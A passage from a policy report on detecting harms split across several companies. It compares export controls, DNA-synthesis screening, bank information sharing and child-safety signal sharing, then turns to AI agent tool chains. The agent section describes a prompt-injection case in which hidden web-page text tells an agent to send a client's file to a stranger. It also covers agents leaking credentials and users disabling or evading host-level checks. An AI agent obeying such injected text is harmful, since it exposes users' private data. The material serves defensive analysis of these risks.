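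Controls have made the trade more expensive, so Russia gets fewer components for the same money. The Bank of Finland's research institute for emerging economies estimated that prices for restricted goods shipped from China to Russia rose by 87% between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9% for other buyers. But imports seem to have fallen less than governments hoped. The Kyiv School of Economics estimated that Russia's imports of the most important battlefield goods were only about 10% lower in the first ten months of 2023 than before the sanctions.

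In October 2024, BIS recommended that banks look closely at transactions involving high-priority items and Russia since 2023, according to *BIS Issues Guidance to Financial Institutions on Best Practices* (2024). BIS also referred them to the Trade Integrity Project for information about companies, so a bank can learn what a customer's own paperwork doesn't show.

Banks usually know less than exporters about the goods. MassPoint PLLC, a law firm, explains that banks must still inquire when something suggests a violation, and may not deliberately avoid learning of one. This is a useful precedent for AI providers because it adjusts the duty to the information a company has, while still requiring the company to pay attention.

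### When harmless facts add up to a secret

Trade controls mostly deal with goods, but the US government has a rule about combining information. Executive Order 13526, issued in 2009, allows officials to classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal a connection that the separate items don't, and that connection meets the usual standard for classification. For example, a fuel delivery record, a staff rota and a list of hotel bookings might each be harmless, but together they could show when a military unit will leave.

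This is the closest legal equivalent to a harm that arises from combining pieces of text. It works because an official can examine the whole compilation and decide whether it reveals something new. It applies only to information the government owns, produces or controls, so it can't stop a private person from putting public facts together.

The government tried to do that under a different law in 1979. The journalist Howard Morland had written an article for *The Progressive* magazine about how a hydrogen bomb works, and said he had pieced it together from unclassified sources and interviews. A judge blocked publication under the Atomic Energy Act. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper published similar information, and the magazine printed the article. The court order against one publisher had little effect once others could assemble the same facts.

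An AI provider could apply the compilation rule to its own answers, as Magnet does, but not to other companies' answers, which it never sees.

### What an AI provider can know about purpose

In some ways an AI provider is better placed than a chip maker to learn the intended use, because people often explain to a model what they are working on, while a chip maker receives an order form. Under a US-style standard, the Moscow procurement manager's briefings on getting around trade controls would have given Anthropic much more than a warning sign.

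The provider can also look for mismatches between a customer's stated business and their requests. A self-described flower shop that keeps asking about missile guidance is like a bakery that orders lasers. But many AI customers never say who they are, and curiosity is a good reason to ask about something outside one's job. The check also misses a fake shop whose stated business fits its requests.

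Providers could ask customers to state their purpose, as exporters do. This is reasonable for a specialised capability, but people would soon tire of explaining routine requests, such as translating a paragraph, and fraudsters would lie about their purpose.

The rule against self-blinding raises a more awkward question about how long providers keep their records. A provider that deleted conversations to avoid learning about misuse would be doing roughly what BIS warns exporters against. Protecting customers' privacy would be a much better reason to delete them, but the provider would still be unable to check earlier conversations when a warning arrived. Under Google Cloud's default rules, for example, a harmless-looking request usually leaves no log, so a notice in March might not help Google find a component that the customer obtained in January.

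It is also unclear how far existing export law covers AI answers. The EU regulation defines technical assistance to include instruction, advice and the transfer of working knowledge by electronic means. Read literally, this could include a model's advice on running controlled equipment. But the EU-wide duties apply to assistance with listed items and exempt information in the public domain and basic scientific research, so most components of a combined harm would fall outside them.

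A government notice could fill the gap in some cases. An intelligence agency tracking a network like Khan's could tell several AI providers that a particular customer was buying for a weapons programme. Each provider could then reread the customer's routine engineering questions with that purpose in mind. Such a notice would be much narrower than the June 2026 order that led Anthropic to shut off two models for everyone, because it would name a customer and a forbidden use. It would need an identifier that the provider could match to an account, and the agency would have to accept that a sudden ban might alert the people it was watching. The provider also couldn't recall answers it had already given, whereas BIS can stop a shipment already at sea.

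A notice from another provider would carry less authority, and the sender might be mistaken or want to harm a competitor's business. It would make more sense to treat the notice as a warning sign, which obliges the recipient to investigate the account but not to close it. The recipient would also need someone responsible for reading such notices, or it could miss one, like the exporter whose tip-off went unread.

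The Australia Group's consultation rule may be easier to copy. Before giving someone vetted access to a model such as Mythos, a provider could ask whether another company had refused the same applicant for a similar capability, and why. Applicants for vetted access already identify themselves. The check would miss the fraudster with the fake shop, though, because nobody applies for permission to have a web page written.

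## Whether sellers who each see one part can see the whole, judged by gene synthesis, banking and child safety

Sharing refusals can stop a rejected buyer from trying the next seller, but it doesn't help with a buyer nobody has rejected. Companies that make DNA to order, banks and social media platforms all have some customers who spread harmful activity over several firms, and all three industries have tried to combine what their members see. The pharmacies that shared the NPLEx log only had to add up the grams of one medicine, but the other three industries first had to decide what was worth sharing, as AI providers would.

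### Orders for dangerous DNA

Laboratories usually order genes online. They send the supplier a sequence, written as a string of letters, and the supplier makes the DNA and ships it. In 2002 scientists showed they could make poliovirus from synthetic DNA, and within a few years private companies had developed software to screen orders, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026). The US government published its first voluntary guidance in 2010.

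Gene synthesis suppliers check both the order and the customer. *CRC-Screen* (2026) describes how they compare each sequence with lists of known pathogens and toxins, and how staff review any matches. Sometimes the customer must give further assurances. As with designer precursors, a redesigned product can escape the list, and AI can help to redesign a protein so that it still works but no longer resembles the listed one.

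A DNA supplier can often tell which dangerous virus a fragment comes from, even though the fragment is harmless by itself. Most components of a combined harm are harder to link to the whole. For example, nobody could tell from a translated invitation that it belonged to a fake shop.

Suppliers may sell a fragment even when they recognise it. Most of the 38 suppliers tested in 2024 filled orders for parts of the 1918 influenza virus. Several later explained that they had noticed controlled sequences but shipped the fragments because they were legal and individually harmless, according to *Assembling unregulated DNA segments bypasses synthesis screening*. They had no way to detect an order split between suppliers. Several added that they would lose customers to less cautious firms if they asked for proof of authorisation.

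The International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), an industry group, encourages its members to tell each other about problematic orders and customers. But *Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis* reported in 2024 that members rarely did so, and suggested that they may be uncomfortable sharing sensitive customer information. For example, a drug company's orders could reveal an unannounced product.

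### Proposals to join split orders

SecureDNA, a free screening service run by a nonprofit, could get around some of this reluctance. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, a paper by its developers, proposes that the service track which pieces of a controlled sequence customers have ordered from different suppliers. The service keeps the orders private. If the pieces began to form the whole sequence, it would notify the suppliers or the police, and the suppliers could pause the orders and demand proof of authorisation for the remaining pieces.

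This would work like the union of components that three AI providers could calculate, except that the dangerous sequence itself could help link the orders, because a buyer who used a different name with each supplier would still be ordering pieces of the same virus. But several honest laboratories may be working on that virus at the same time, so the service would still need some customer information to tell them apart from one buyer with several names.

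Governments could instead require suppliers to log their orders and then compare the logs. SecureDNA's developers think this is unlikely to work across borders because countries would have to share the data. Mehta and Hopkins (2026) similarly warn in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that mistrust between the United States and China can hinder the sharing of information about suspicious customers, although large Chinese suppliers such as BGI have joined the IGSC.

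Within one country, the obstacle may be legal risk. *Securing the U.S. nucleic acid synthesis industry* proposes a safe harbour that would let suppliers share critical information without being liable for doing so. The proposal is modelled on a network in which American aviation companies share safety data to find hazards that affect the whole system. Joint detection of split orders is still only a proposal, so it has no results to compare with those from banking or child safety.

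### DNA rules in late 2026

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy that requires anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. According to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security nonprofit, suppliers must verify customers, screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of a sequence) and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening systems. The policy also covers new benchtop machines that make DNA inside a laboratory, which must not run a job unless an approved screener has authorised it. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

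Approved screeners must report flagged orders to federal authorities such as the FBI, and suppliers must report concerns they can't resolve, so one authority may be able to compare suspicious orders from several suppliers. But it will see only flagged orders, and the policy doesn't cover buyers without federal funding. *US Issues New Rules on Synthetic DNA* (Wang Fang, 2026) reports an objection from Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, that people could still split an order into short pieces among several suppliers. Two bills in Congress would go further, and NTI wants lawmakers to merge them into a single law that covers every supplier.

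The European Union has proposed mandatory screening for all companies that make or sell synthetic DNA there, with fines of up to 5% of annual global revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect adoption in 2027. The United Kingdom has had voluntary screening guidance since October 2024.

The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter in June 2026 calling for mandatory screening of nucleic acid synthesis in the United States, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The letter, *Open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping*, asks suppliers to record orders so that investigators can trace a threat even when the individual sequences "would not raise concern in isolation".

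The same argument applies to AI providers, although Google Cloud, for example, usually doesn't log requests that look harmless by default. AI providers have a good reason to keep fewer records than gene synthesis companies, since a year of conversations reveals far more about a person's private life than a DNA order does.

Some biosecurity funders want to combine information from beyond the DNA industry. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian, 2026) describes Sentinel Bio's plans to look for signs of misuse at contract research companies, automated laboratories and sellers of live pathogens. Sentinel Bio also wants better ways to pass those signs to the police. A DNA supplier and a contract laboratory may each know something the other needs, and because they sell different things, they have less reason to worry about losing customers to each other.

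### Cash deposits and suspicious-activity reports

Banks have dealt with splitting for much longer. American banks have had to report cash transactions above $10,000 since the 1970s, so criminals learned to avoid the reports by making smaller deposits, which is called structuring. Someone with $27,000 might make three deposits of $9,000. Structuring is a crime even if the person earned the money honestly.

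If all three deposits reach the same bank on the same day, the bank has to add them together and report the total. If they arrive on different days, the bank may notice the pattern and file a suspicious-activity report. But if they go to three different banks, each bank sees only one deposit of $9,000, which a busy restaurant might make after a weekend.

All suspicious-activity reports in the United States go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury. Investigators can search them by name or account, so they may learn from several banks' reports what no single bank knew. Banks must verify their customers' identities, which makes the reports much easier to match than records that contain only an email address.

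FinCEN received about 4.6 million of these reports in the 2023 financial year. Banks have a strong incentive to report too much, because a regulator may fine them for missing something but is unlikely to punish them for an unnecessary report. Yet a bank that notices nothing odd about its one deposit still won't file a report. An AI reporting centre would have the same two problems, and its records would be harder to match.

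### Sharing between banks under section 314(b)

Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act, passed in 2001, also lets banks and other financial institutions share information with each other about people they suspect of money laundering or financing terrorism. Participation is voluntary, but institutions that take part must register with FinCEN, check that the other institution has registered too, and protect what they receive. If they follow these rules, the law shields them from lawsuits over the sharing.

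Suppose an investigator at one bank wonders why a small furniture company has sent $80,000 to an account at another bank. The transfer identifies the receiving bank, so the investigator knows whom to ask. That bank may know that the recipient is a timber merchant, or that the recipient sent the money on to a third bank within minutes.

AI providers don't have this kind of trail. When a fraudster uses one company's model to write a web page and another's to translate a message, neither company has a record of the other's involvement. To find the connection, a provider would have to ask every competitor about every customer it suspected, or use a matching system such as private set intersection.

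It's hard to say how much crime section 314(b) has prevented. Banks that share information probably write better reports, but no published statistic separates the value of that information from the value of everything else investigators knew.

### Singapore's COSMIC platform

Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), launched a more organised system called COSMIC in April 2024 with six large banks. It covers three risks: shell companies, the abuse of trade finance, and money for weapons proliferation. A bank can use it in three ways:

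- It can ask another bank about a customer who shows certain warning signs.
- It can volunteer information to another bank when the signs are more serious.
- It can place an alert about a customer whose account it's closing because of suspected crime.

The threshold for sending a message rises with the harm a mistake could do to the customer, so it's higher for an alert that every member can read than for a question. Before a bank closes an account because of information from COSMIC, it's supposed to make its own assessment and give the customer a chance to explain. An AI pool could copy both safeguards fairly easily.

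COSMIC still depends on one bank noticing something suspicious. If a company's payments looked ordinary to all six banks, none would have grounds to ask the others about it. MAS hasn't published enough to show how many laundering schemes the platform has stopped, or how many honest companies have had to explain themselves.

### The Dutch attempt to monitor everyone's payments

Five Dutch banks tried to remove the need for that first suspicion. In 2020 ABN AMRO, ING, Rabobank, Triodos Bank and de Volksbank founded Transactie Monitoring Nederland (TMNL), which analysed their business customers' payments together. The banks replaced names and account numbers with consistent pseudonyms before sending the data, so TMNL could follow money from one bank to another without knowing whose it was. It sent alerts to the banks, which could identify their own customers and investigate.

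For example, company A might pay company B for consulting, B might pay company C for equipment, and C might pay A for rent. If the companies use three different banks, each bank sees one payment in and one out, but TMNL could see the money returning to A. Of the schemes here that have operated, TMNL is the closest to a pool that combines AI components, because it could find a pattern even if every piece looked ordinary.

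The banks said TMNL found suspicious networks they couldn't have found alone. That is believable, but the public evidence doesn't show how much laundering it prevented. In 2023, the Bank for International Settlements tested similar methods on artificial payment data in an experiment called Project Aurora. Joint analysis found up to three times as much money laundering as the rules that single banks typically use, with up to 80% fewer false alarms. Some of that improvement came from better detection methods, though, and real criminals would adapt.

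TMNL closed because of the law. The Dutch government had planned legislation to allow more joint monitoring, which the Dutch data protection authority criticised in 2022 as mass surveillance. In 2024 the EU adopted an anti-money-laundering regulation that lets banks share information mainly about customers who are higher-risk or whose risk they still need to determine. It doesn't let them pool everyone's payments to look for patterns. The banks began winding TMNL down that year, although the regulation applies only from July 2027.

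### Fingerprints of known images

The most successful form of information sharing between technology companies is in child safety. When a company finds an image of child sexual abuse, it can turn the image into a fingerprint, called a perceptual hash, which other companies can use to look for matches without handling the image. Unlike an ordinary hash, which changes completely if a single pixel changes, a perceptual hash changes only a little, so it can still match a copy that someone has resized or saved in another format.

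A very simple version would divide a picture into eight squares and write 1 for each square that is brighter than average and 0 for each that is darker:

- The known image: 1 0 1 1 0 0 1 0
- A resized copy: 1 0 1 1 0 1 1 0
- An unrelated picture: 0 1 1 0 0 1 0 1

The copy's fingerprint differs from the known image's in one place, and the unrelated picture's differs in six, so a system that allowed one or two differences would match only the copy. Real systems use much longer fingerprints.

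*How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders* (Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues, 2026) explains why this has worked so well. Historically, the same few hundred thousand images circulated repeatedly, and almost every country bans them. In the United States, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) distributes fingerprints to companies and receives their reports. It received more than 20 million in 2024, though not all came from fingerprint matches.

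In *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety*, Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026) note that US law requires AI providers to report child sexual abuse material, and that providers can use fingerprints of the images even though they generally can't hold the images themselves. So providers can share information across companies when the item is clearly illegal and the law sets out what they must do.

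A fingerprint wouldn't help much with the fake shop. AI models write new text for each request, so there may be no earlier copy of the translated invitation to match. A system could compare meanings instead of exact words, but it would then match thousands of invitations from honest shops. A match is enough evidence when the file is a known abuse image, because that image is harmful wherever it turns up, but a provider can't tell from a matching invitation whether the shop has anything to sell.

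Even for images, fingerprints miss anything new. Kale and colleagues trained an image model on separate pictures of blonde people and people wearing glasses. The model could then produce blonde people wearing glasses, although the training data contained none. They used this harmless example to show how a model may combine innocent pictures of children with adult material. Removing every known abuse image from the training data therefore isn't enough to prevent this harm, because the combination happens inside a single model.

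### What Lantern's members share

Fingerprints identify images, but offenders also approach children on one service and continue the conversation on another. The Tech Coalition, an industry group, launched Lantern in 2023 so that companies could warn each other about such activity. By the end of 2025 it had 31 members, 28 of them technology companies and three financial institutions.

A company that finds child exploitation on its own service reviews the case by hand and can then upload a signal to Lantern, such as a username or web address. Other members search their own services for it. They must investigate independently before they act, and Lantern doesn't close accounts automatically. Members have a legal agreement with each other and don't accept contributions from governments, according to BSR, a consultancy that reviewed the programme's effects on human rights.

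Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025* breaks down the 983,602 signals that members shared that year:

| Type of signal | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Web addresses | 574,702 | 58.4% |
| Fingerprints and other hashes | 369,230 | 37.5% |
| Keywords and AI prompts | 32,729 | 3.3% |
| Account information | 6,941 | 0.7% |

Cross-provider monitoring of AI customers would depend mostly on account information, which is the smallest category but very important for some offences. It made up 96% of the 2,375 signals about grooming, in which an adult gains a child's trust in order to abuse them. When the harm is in someone's behaviour, companies have no known image to match, so they have to identify the person.

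Members reported acting against about 31,500 accounts in 2025 because of Lantern, beyond those the original company had already dealt with. That was less than a third of the 102,082 given for 2024 in Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2024*, even though the number of companies meeting the programme's standard for active participation rose from 12 to 23. Tech Coalition warns against reading too much into such changes, since companies report results voluntarily and keep changing how they count them. It also acknowledges that some signals arrive too late to be useful, and it wants members to send several identifiers for each offender to improve the chance of a match.

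These figures show that sharing leads to action, but not how often members flag innocent people. Individual cases better show what a company can gain. In one, Meta shared information about a network that appeared to be selling abuse material, and Block, which runs the payment service Cash App, used it to find 18 accounts connected to suspected sales or purchases. Without Meta's information, Block would have had difficulty telling that the payments were related to child abuse.

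Block was in a similar position to an AI provider that supplies a harmless component. It had the payment records but needed another company to tell it what they meant. Meta could do that because it had seen incriminating activity on its own service.

AI companies are only beginning to appear in this system. Members shared 5,641 signals about AI-related content in 2025, up from 327 the year before. All were web addresses shared by social media companies, and most led to services that turn ordinary photographs into nude images. The Tech Coalition planned to set up a group in 2026 for members that offer AI services.

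### Which conditions AI providers meet

The schemes differ most in what sets off the sharing and how members recognise a match:

| Scheme | What starts the sharing | Join key | Legal basis | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IGSC warnings | A problematic order or customer | Customer's details | Voluntary industry protocol | Members rarely used it |
| Section 314(b) | Suspicion about a customer | Verified identity, account numbers | Protection from lawsuits | No good public measure |
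| COSMIC | Set warning signs | Company's identity | Singapore statute | Too little published to judge |
| TMNL | Nothing, since it analysed all business payments | Pseudonymous account numbers | Dutch law, later overtaken by EU limits | Found networks across banks, then closed |
| Image fingerprints | A known illegal image | The image itself | US reporting law | Widely used |
| Lantern | Confirmed exploitation | Usernames, web addresses, hashes | Agreement between members | Action against about 31,500 accounts in 2025 |

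Fingerprints and Lantern have the best public results, and both start with something a member already knows is harmful. AI providers can start the same way in many of the cases they have published. In the Mexican breach, for example, Anthropic could have warned OpenAI through a system like Lantern. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement already works this way for weapons and cyberattacks, but no comparable agreement covers ordinary fraud.

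Providers can't show grounds for suspicion when every request is routine, so they would need something like TMNL, which compared everyone's records before anybody was under suspicion. TMNL had better data than an AI pool would, because payments have definite amounts and can be traced by account number. If pooling records of business payments is too intrusive under European law, pooling private conversations probably is too.

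AI providers also identify their customers less well than banks do, except for the few capabilities that require vetted access. To match banks, they would have to demand identity documents from every user, including those who only want a letter translated.

Providers have clear legal duties for child abuse images, and American companies have some legal protection when they share technical signs of a cyberattack. But no law like section 314(b) protects an AI provider that tells a competitor about a suspected fraudster. Without such protection, a cautious legal department will probably advise against sharing, much as DNA suppliers hesitate to discuss their customers.

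Lantern and COSMIC both require participants to investigate a warning before acting on it. The large AI companies have staff who can do this, but smaller providers may not. Smaller providers may also have little reason to join, because a provider that asks more questions than its competitors could lose business, as the DNA suppliers feared. A rule that applied to every provider would remove that disadvantage.

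For the fake shop, the most useful member of a pool might be the payment company rather than an AI company. Once customers complained, the payment company could send the shop's web address to the AI providers, much as Meta sent its information to Block.

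## Who can see the whole in an agent's chain of tools

A payment company and an AI provider have to exchange records because each handles only part of a fraud. When an agent carries out the whole fraud, one program passes on every tool request, which puts much more of the evidence in one place.

### How an agent calls its tools

An AI model produces only text, so it needs a program, called the host, to act on that text. The Claude desktop app and the code editor Cursor are both hosts. The host sends the model the user's request and a description of each available tool. The model can use a tool by writing its name and inputs in a fixed format. The host then makes the call and returns the result to the model, which writes either another tool call or an answer to the user.

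Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) sets the format of messages between hosts and tools, so a supplier can write a tool once and have it work with every compatible host. The supplier offers its tools through a server, which may run on the user's computer or elsewhere. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million downloads a month of the protocol's development kits and more than 950 servers in Claude's directory.

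Under Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), a server shouldn't be able to read the whole conversation or "see into" other servers. The host keeps the full history and controls what passes between them. This protects privacy, but it means that each tool supplier, like the company that translated the fake shop's invitation, sees only its own part of the task.

### How three permitted tools can leak a file

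Suppose an accountant connects an agent to three servers. One reads files on her computer, another fetches web pages and the third sends messages. She asks the agent to look up a new tax rule and send a colleague a summary. One page the agent fetches contains hidden text telling any AI that reads it to send a client's file to a stranger. Models can't reliably tell a user's instructions from those in a web page, so the agent may send the file. This kind of attack is called prompt injection.

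The accountant meant no harm and had permitted all three tools. Each supplier received an ordinary request to read a file, fetch a page or deliver a message.

Files can also leak without an attacker. *MCPHunt* (2026) tested five models on 147 tasks that involved reading from one system and writing to another. Although nobody tried to trick them, the models passed on passwords or other credentials against policy at rates of 11.5% to 41.3%, copying them along with the other data.

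In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) warned users to avoid ever combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. He had collected dozens of examples of this vulnerability in well-known products. The vendors had fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the route by which data could leave. But he argued that vendors can't protect people who mix tools from different sources, as MCP encourages them to do. He was also deeply suspicious of products that claim to detect 95% of such attacks, because he considers that rate a failing grade in web security.

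Tools that could play a part in a leak of this kind are common. In *Parasites in the Toolchain*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025) examined 12,230 tools on 1,360 servers and found 1,062 such tools, spread over 370 servers.

### Rules that forbid combinations

A host can refuse a combination of tools even if it would allow each of them separately. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) lets an agent do no more than two of three things in one session: process untrustworthy input, access private data or sensitive systems, and change something or communicate externally. If a task needs all three, a person must supervise it or there must be some other reliable check. The accountant could comply in any of three ways:

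| What she restricts | What the agent can still do |
|---|---|
| Untrusted pages | Read client files and send messages, but use only websites she trusts |
| Private files | Research the tax rule on any website and send the summary |
| Sending messages | Read files and any website, then draft a message for her to approve |

She loses nothing when the files are restricted, because the task never required them. Meta also allows an agent to change its permissions partway through a session. For example, it could browse the web first and then lose the ability to communicate before it opens any private files.

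The rule targets prompt injection and does little to prevent accidents. An agent that reads private files and sends messages complies as long as it reads nothing untrusted, but it could still attach the wrong file. The office agent that published its colleagues' home addresses might have complied too. Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't cover agents' mistakes, and that a user may approve a warning without thinking.

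### Deriving one policy for a whole chain

*Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues, 2026) also deals with accidents, by tracking how sensitive the data is. The paper's system, the Dynamic Security Control Compositor (DSCC), came out of Microsoft in July 2026.

Each tool has a policy with six parts. They cover the most sensitive data it handles (Public, Internal, Confidential or Restricted), whether that data must stay inside the organisation, which way data flows, where on the network the tool may run, how long a session may last, and which standard security controls apply. Each control is set to allow, restrict or deny. When a session begins, DSCC combines the policies of all its tools in four steps:

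1. It rejects policies that contradict each other, such as one that forbids sending data out and another that permits use on the public internet.
2. For each security control, it adopts the strictest setting in any tool's policy.
3. It gives the session the highest sensitivity level of any tool and applies any ban on sending data out to all of them. It rejects the session if Confidential or Restricted data would share it with a tool that can send data outside, or if no part of the network is open to every tool.
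4. It compares the combined controls with the combined flow of data, and rejects the session if the flow would break a control set to deny.

Each step takes the strictest value or keeps only what all the tools allow, so adding a tool can tighten the session's policy but never loosen it. DSCC has to check the whole set of tools, because checking them in pairs can miss a conflict. Suppose three tools may run in network zones {A, B}, {B, C} and {A, C}. Any two of them share a zone, but no zone is open to all three.

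The researchers' own catalogue has policies for tools like the accountant's:

| Tool | Most sensitive data | Can send data outside? |
|---|---|---|
| File reader | Confidential | No |
| Web client | Public | Yes |
| Email sender | Internal | Yes |
| The session as a whole | Confidential | Yes, so DSCC rejects it |

DSCC would also reject the file reader and email sender without the web client, a pair that the Rule of Two allows.

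A second check runs during the session. Whenever the agent opens something, DSCC looks up its sensitivity and, if necessary, raises the session's level, which never goes down. In one example, an agent reads public documents, queries confidential salary data and then tries to upload a file to the cloud. DSCC blocks the upload and ends the session. Under the catalogue's policies, however, the first check would have rejected any session containing both the database tool and the upload tool, so the example illustrates the second check but doesn't show that it catches anything the first one misses.

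Schneider and colleagues tested the first check on every pair and triple of the 16 policies that govern their 32 tools. The strict mode requires every tool to have clearance for the session's most sensitive data. The looser mode drops that requirement but still stops sensitive data from leaving.

| Combinations tested | Blocked in strict mode | Blocked in looser mode |
|---|---|---|
| 120 pairs | 95 (79.2%) | 51 (42.5%) |
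| 560 triples | 535 (95.5%) | 339 (60.5%) |

These figures measure how strict DSCC is with this catalogue, not how many leaks it would prevent or how many legitimate tasks it would interrupt. It could interrupt many, since the email policy was incompatible with every other policy in both modes. An agent that could send email couldn't read the company wiki, for example.

Schneider and colleagues argue that a company can correct an overly strict policy but can't take back leaked data. That is a good argument for a bank or a hospital, but somebody still has to write a policy for every tool and revise it when the tool changes. The researchers discuss this upkeep but give no figures for how much delay or computation DSCC adds.

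They also suggest dividing long jobs into shorter chains, each with its own policy. But a new session starts at Public if nobody knows how sensitive its input is, so confidential text carried over from an earlier session could then leave. Providers try to close the same gap by looking across a customer's sessions.

### A survey of 10,121 servers

*Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, November 2026) reports the largest search for risky combinations. The team's system, SCAN-MCP, covered 10,121 servers with 90,200 tools, which they collected between April and July 2025.

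SCAN-MCP first finds the code behind each tool on a server. A language model then summarises where the tool gets its input and what it can do, such as writing a file or running a command. Next, a model judges, for every ordered pair of tools, whether the first could produce something the second uses or needs. If it could, an arrow in a graph links the first tool to the second. Ordinary software follows the arrows to find chains of up to four tools that start with untrusted input and end with an action that could affect the server or expose data to the network.

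The system produced 27,123 reports of possible flaws, most of them unconfirmed, and 8,422 of the reports (31%) involved a chain of tools. The researchers tested all 150 reports from a representative sample of 100 servers and confirmed 124, including 19 of the 20 that involved chains. When they ran only the last tool in each confirmed chain, none of the 19 harmful effects occurred, so the earlier steps seem to have been necessary.

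The 19 chains came from nine servers, so 9% is a better estimate of how often a single server contains a risky combination. Even that is probably an underestimate, because a version of SCAN-MCP with fewer filters found eight more real chains in the same sample, though it also raised far more false alarms.

One confirmed chain involved a widely used server that lets agents control a web browser. Three of the server's ordinary tools, used together, could send a file from the user's computer to a hostile website. The vendor first considered the report outside the project's scope, but about two weeks later it changed how the server handles uploads. It could fix the problem because all three tools were its own.

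SCAN-MCP's graphs cover only the tools of a single server, so they would miss the accountant's leak. Someone who connects ten servers with nine tools each, which is about the survey's average, has 8,010 ordered pairs of tools (90 × 89), of which only 720 (10 × 9 × 8) are within one server. Judging all 8,010 would cost about $3 at the rate Zha and colleagues measured. Tracing data that moves between servers through files, web requests or the conversation itself is a bigger obstacle than the expense. The suppliers also don't know which other servers a particular user has connected.

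### What each company can observe

The host does have that information. The other companies involved have less of it, or have it only in some arrangements:

| Who | What they can usually observe | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The user's request, the tool descriptions, and any results the host sends to the model | Steps that use another provider's model, and anything the host leaves out |
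| Host | Every call, every result and the user's approvals | What happens after a tool has acted |
| Tool supplier | Calls to its own tools | The conversation and all other suppliers' tools |
| Cloud company | Traffic to the servers and gateways it runs | Tools on the user's computer or another cloud |

The model provider is better placed to see the whole chain when an agent connects the services than when a person carries pieces between them by hand. If one model runs the whole chain, its provider may receive the text of the client's file, the hostile web page and the outgoing message. It could then warn the user or have the model refuse. But the host decides what to send to the provider, and it can use a competitor's model for some of the steps.

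Cloud companies may come to see more of an agent's tool calls. Since July 2026, MCP requests have carried the tool's name in a header, so a gateway can block a call without reading its contents. In the release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026), Microsoft describes a service that puts a customer's tools behind one address and monitors them centrally. If a business sent every call through such a service, its cloud company would have nearly as full a record as the host.

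### Whether the host is the best place for a check

For accidents and prompt injection, the host is probably a better place for a check than any one provider. *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (2026) describes a similar leak across two servers, in which each action looks valid alone and the harm is visible only in the combined record. The host has that record and can hold back a message before it goes out, much as an official can classify a compilation of harmless facts before publication. The user in these cases is honest and also wants the check to work.

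But a host that keeps a full record may still fail to detect the harm. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) found that permission for individual calls can't stop sensitive text from going to an approved destination as part of an ordinary message. Rules about private data also wouldn't stop an agent from ordering everything the fake shop needs, unless somebody had labelled the mailing list as sensitive. The host's record would include the fraudster's instructions, which might reveal the purpose, but if the host runs on the fraudster's own computer, nobody else will read them.

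Such a user can also switch the check off, or write a simple host without one. The model provider is then the best remaining place for a check, since it still receives requests from any host that uses its model. If the user also runs an open-weight model, only the tool suppliers and the companies at the point of harm are left to check.

An employer can keep its staff from removing the check by moving it out of the host. *Mandato* (2026) describes a proxy, a program that sits between the agent and the tool servers and inspects every call. The servers accept connections only from the proxy, so an agent can't bypass it. This works for servers the employer controls, but a public translation service has no reason to refuse all other connections.

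Even a well-run check has trouble with tools hosted elsewhere. The defence in *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026) treats any reply from such a tool as the worst case, which is safe but makes those tools less useful.

### Agent identifiers

Suppliers that can't observe the whole chain could still learn something from the data sent with each request, such as an identifier showing which agent is calling and on whose behalf. The July 2026 version of MCP puts the name and version of the calling program in every request, but the program fills these in itself, and they don't identify the user.

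The same version also standardizes the names of the fields that engineers use to trace faults. A trace can follow a call from the host to the server and on to any service the server uses, according to the release candidate notes from Model Context Protocol (2026). If a host used one trace number for a whole task, its suppliers could use that number to match their records after an incident. A user with something to hide could prevent this by having the host send each supplier a different number.

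Few agents identify themselves reliably to the websites they visit. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) found that only 7 of 30 agents published stable identifiers and network addresses that a website could check. For 21 agents, it found no documentation that they disclose by default that they are AI. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes that agents declare their identity, their relationship to the user and their intent, with a cryptographic signature to prevent impersonation. A signature can prove which agent sent a request, but not that the stated intent is true.

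An agent may also pass work to another agent, which then calls a tool. *AI Identity* (2026) found no technical standard that covers this kind of delegation from beginning to end. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that even inside one company, a valid login doesn't establish which actions an agent may take, so security staff must also verify whom it is acting for.

### Tool inventories

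A tool inventory describes what each tool can do, so that a host can recognise a risky combination before using it. MCP already has a basic version, in which suppliers can label a tool as read-only, destructive, safe to repeat or in contact with the outside world. If a label is missing, the host is supposed to assume the riskier case.

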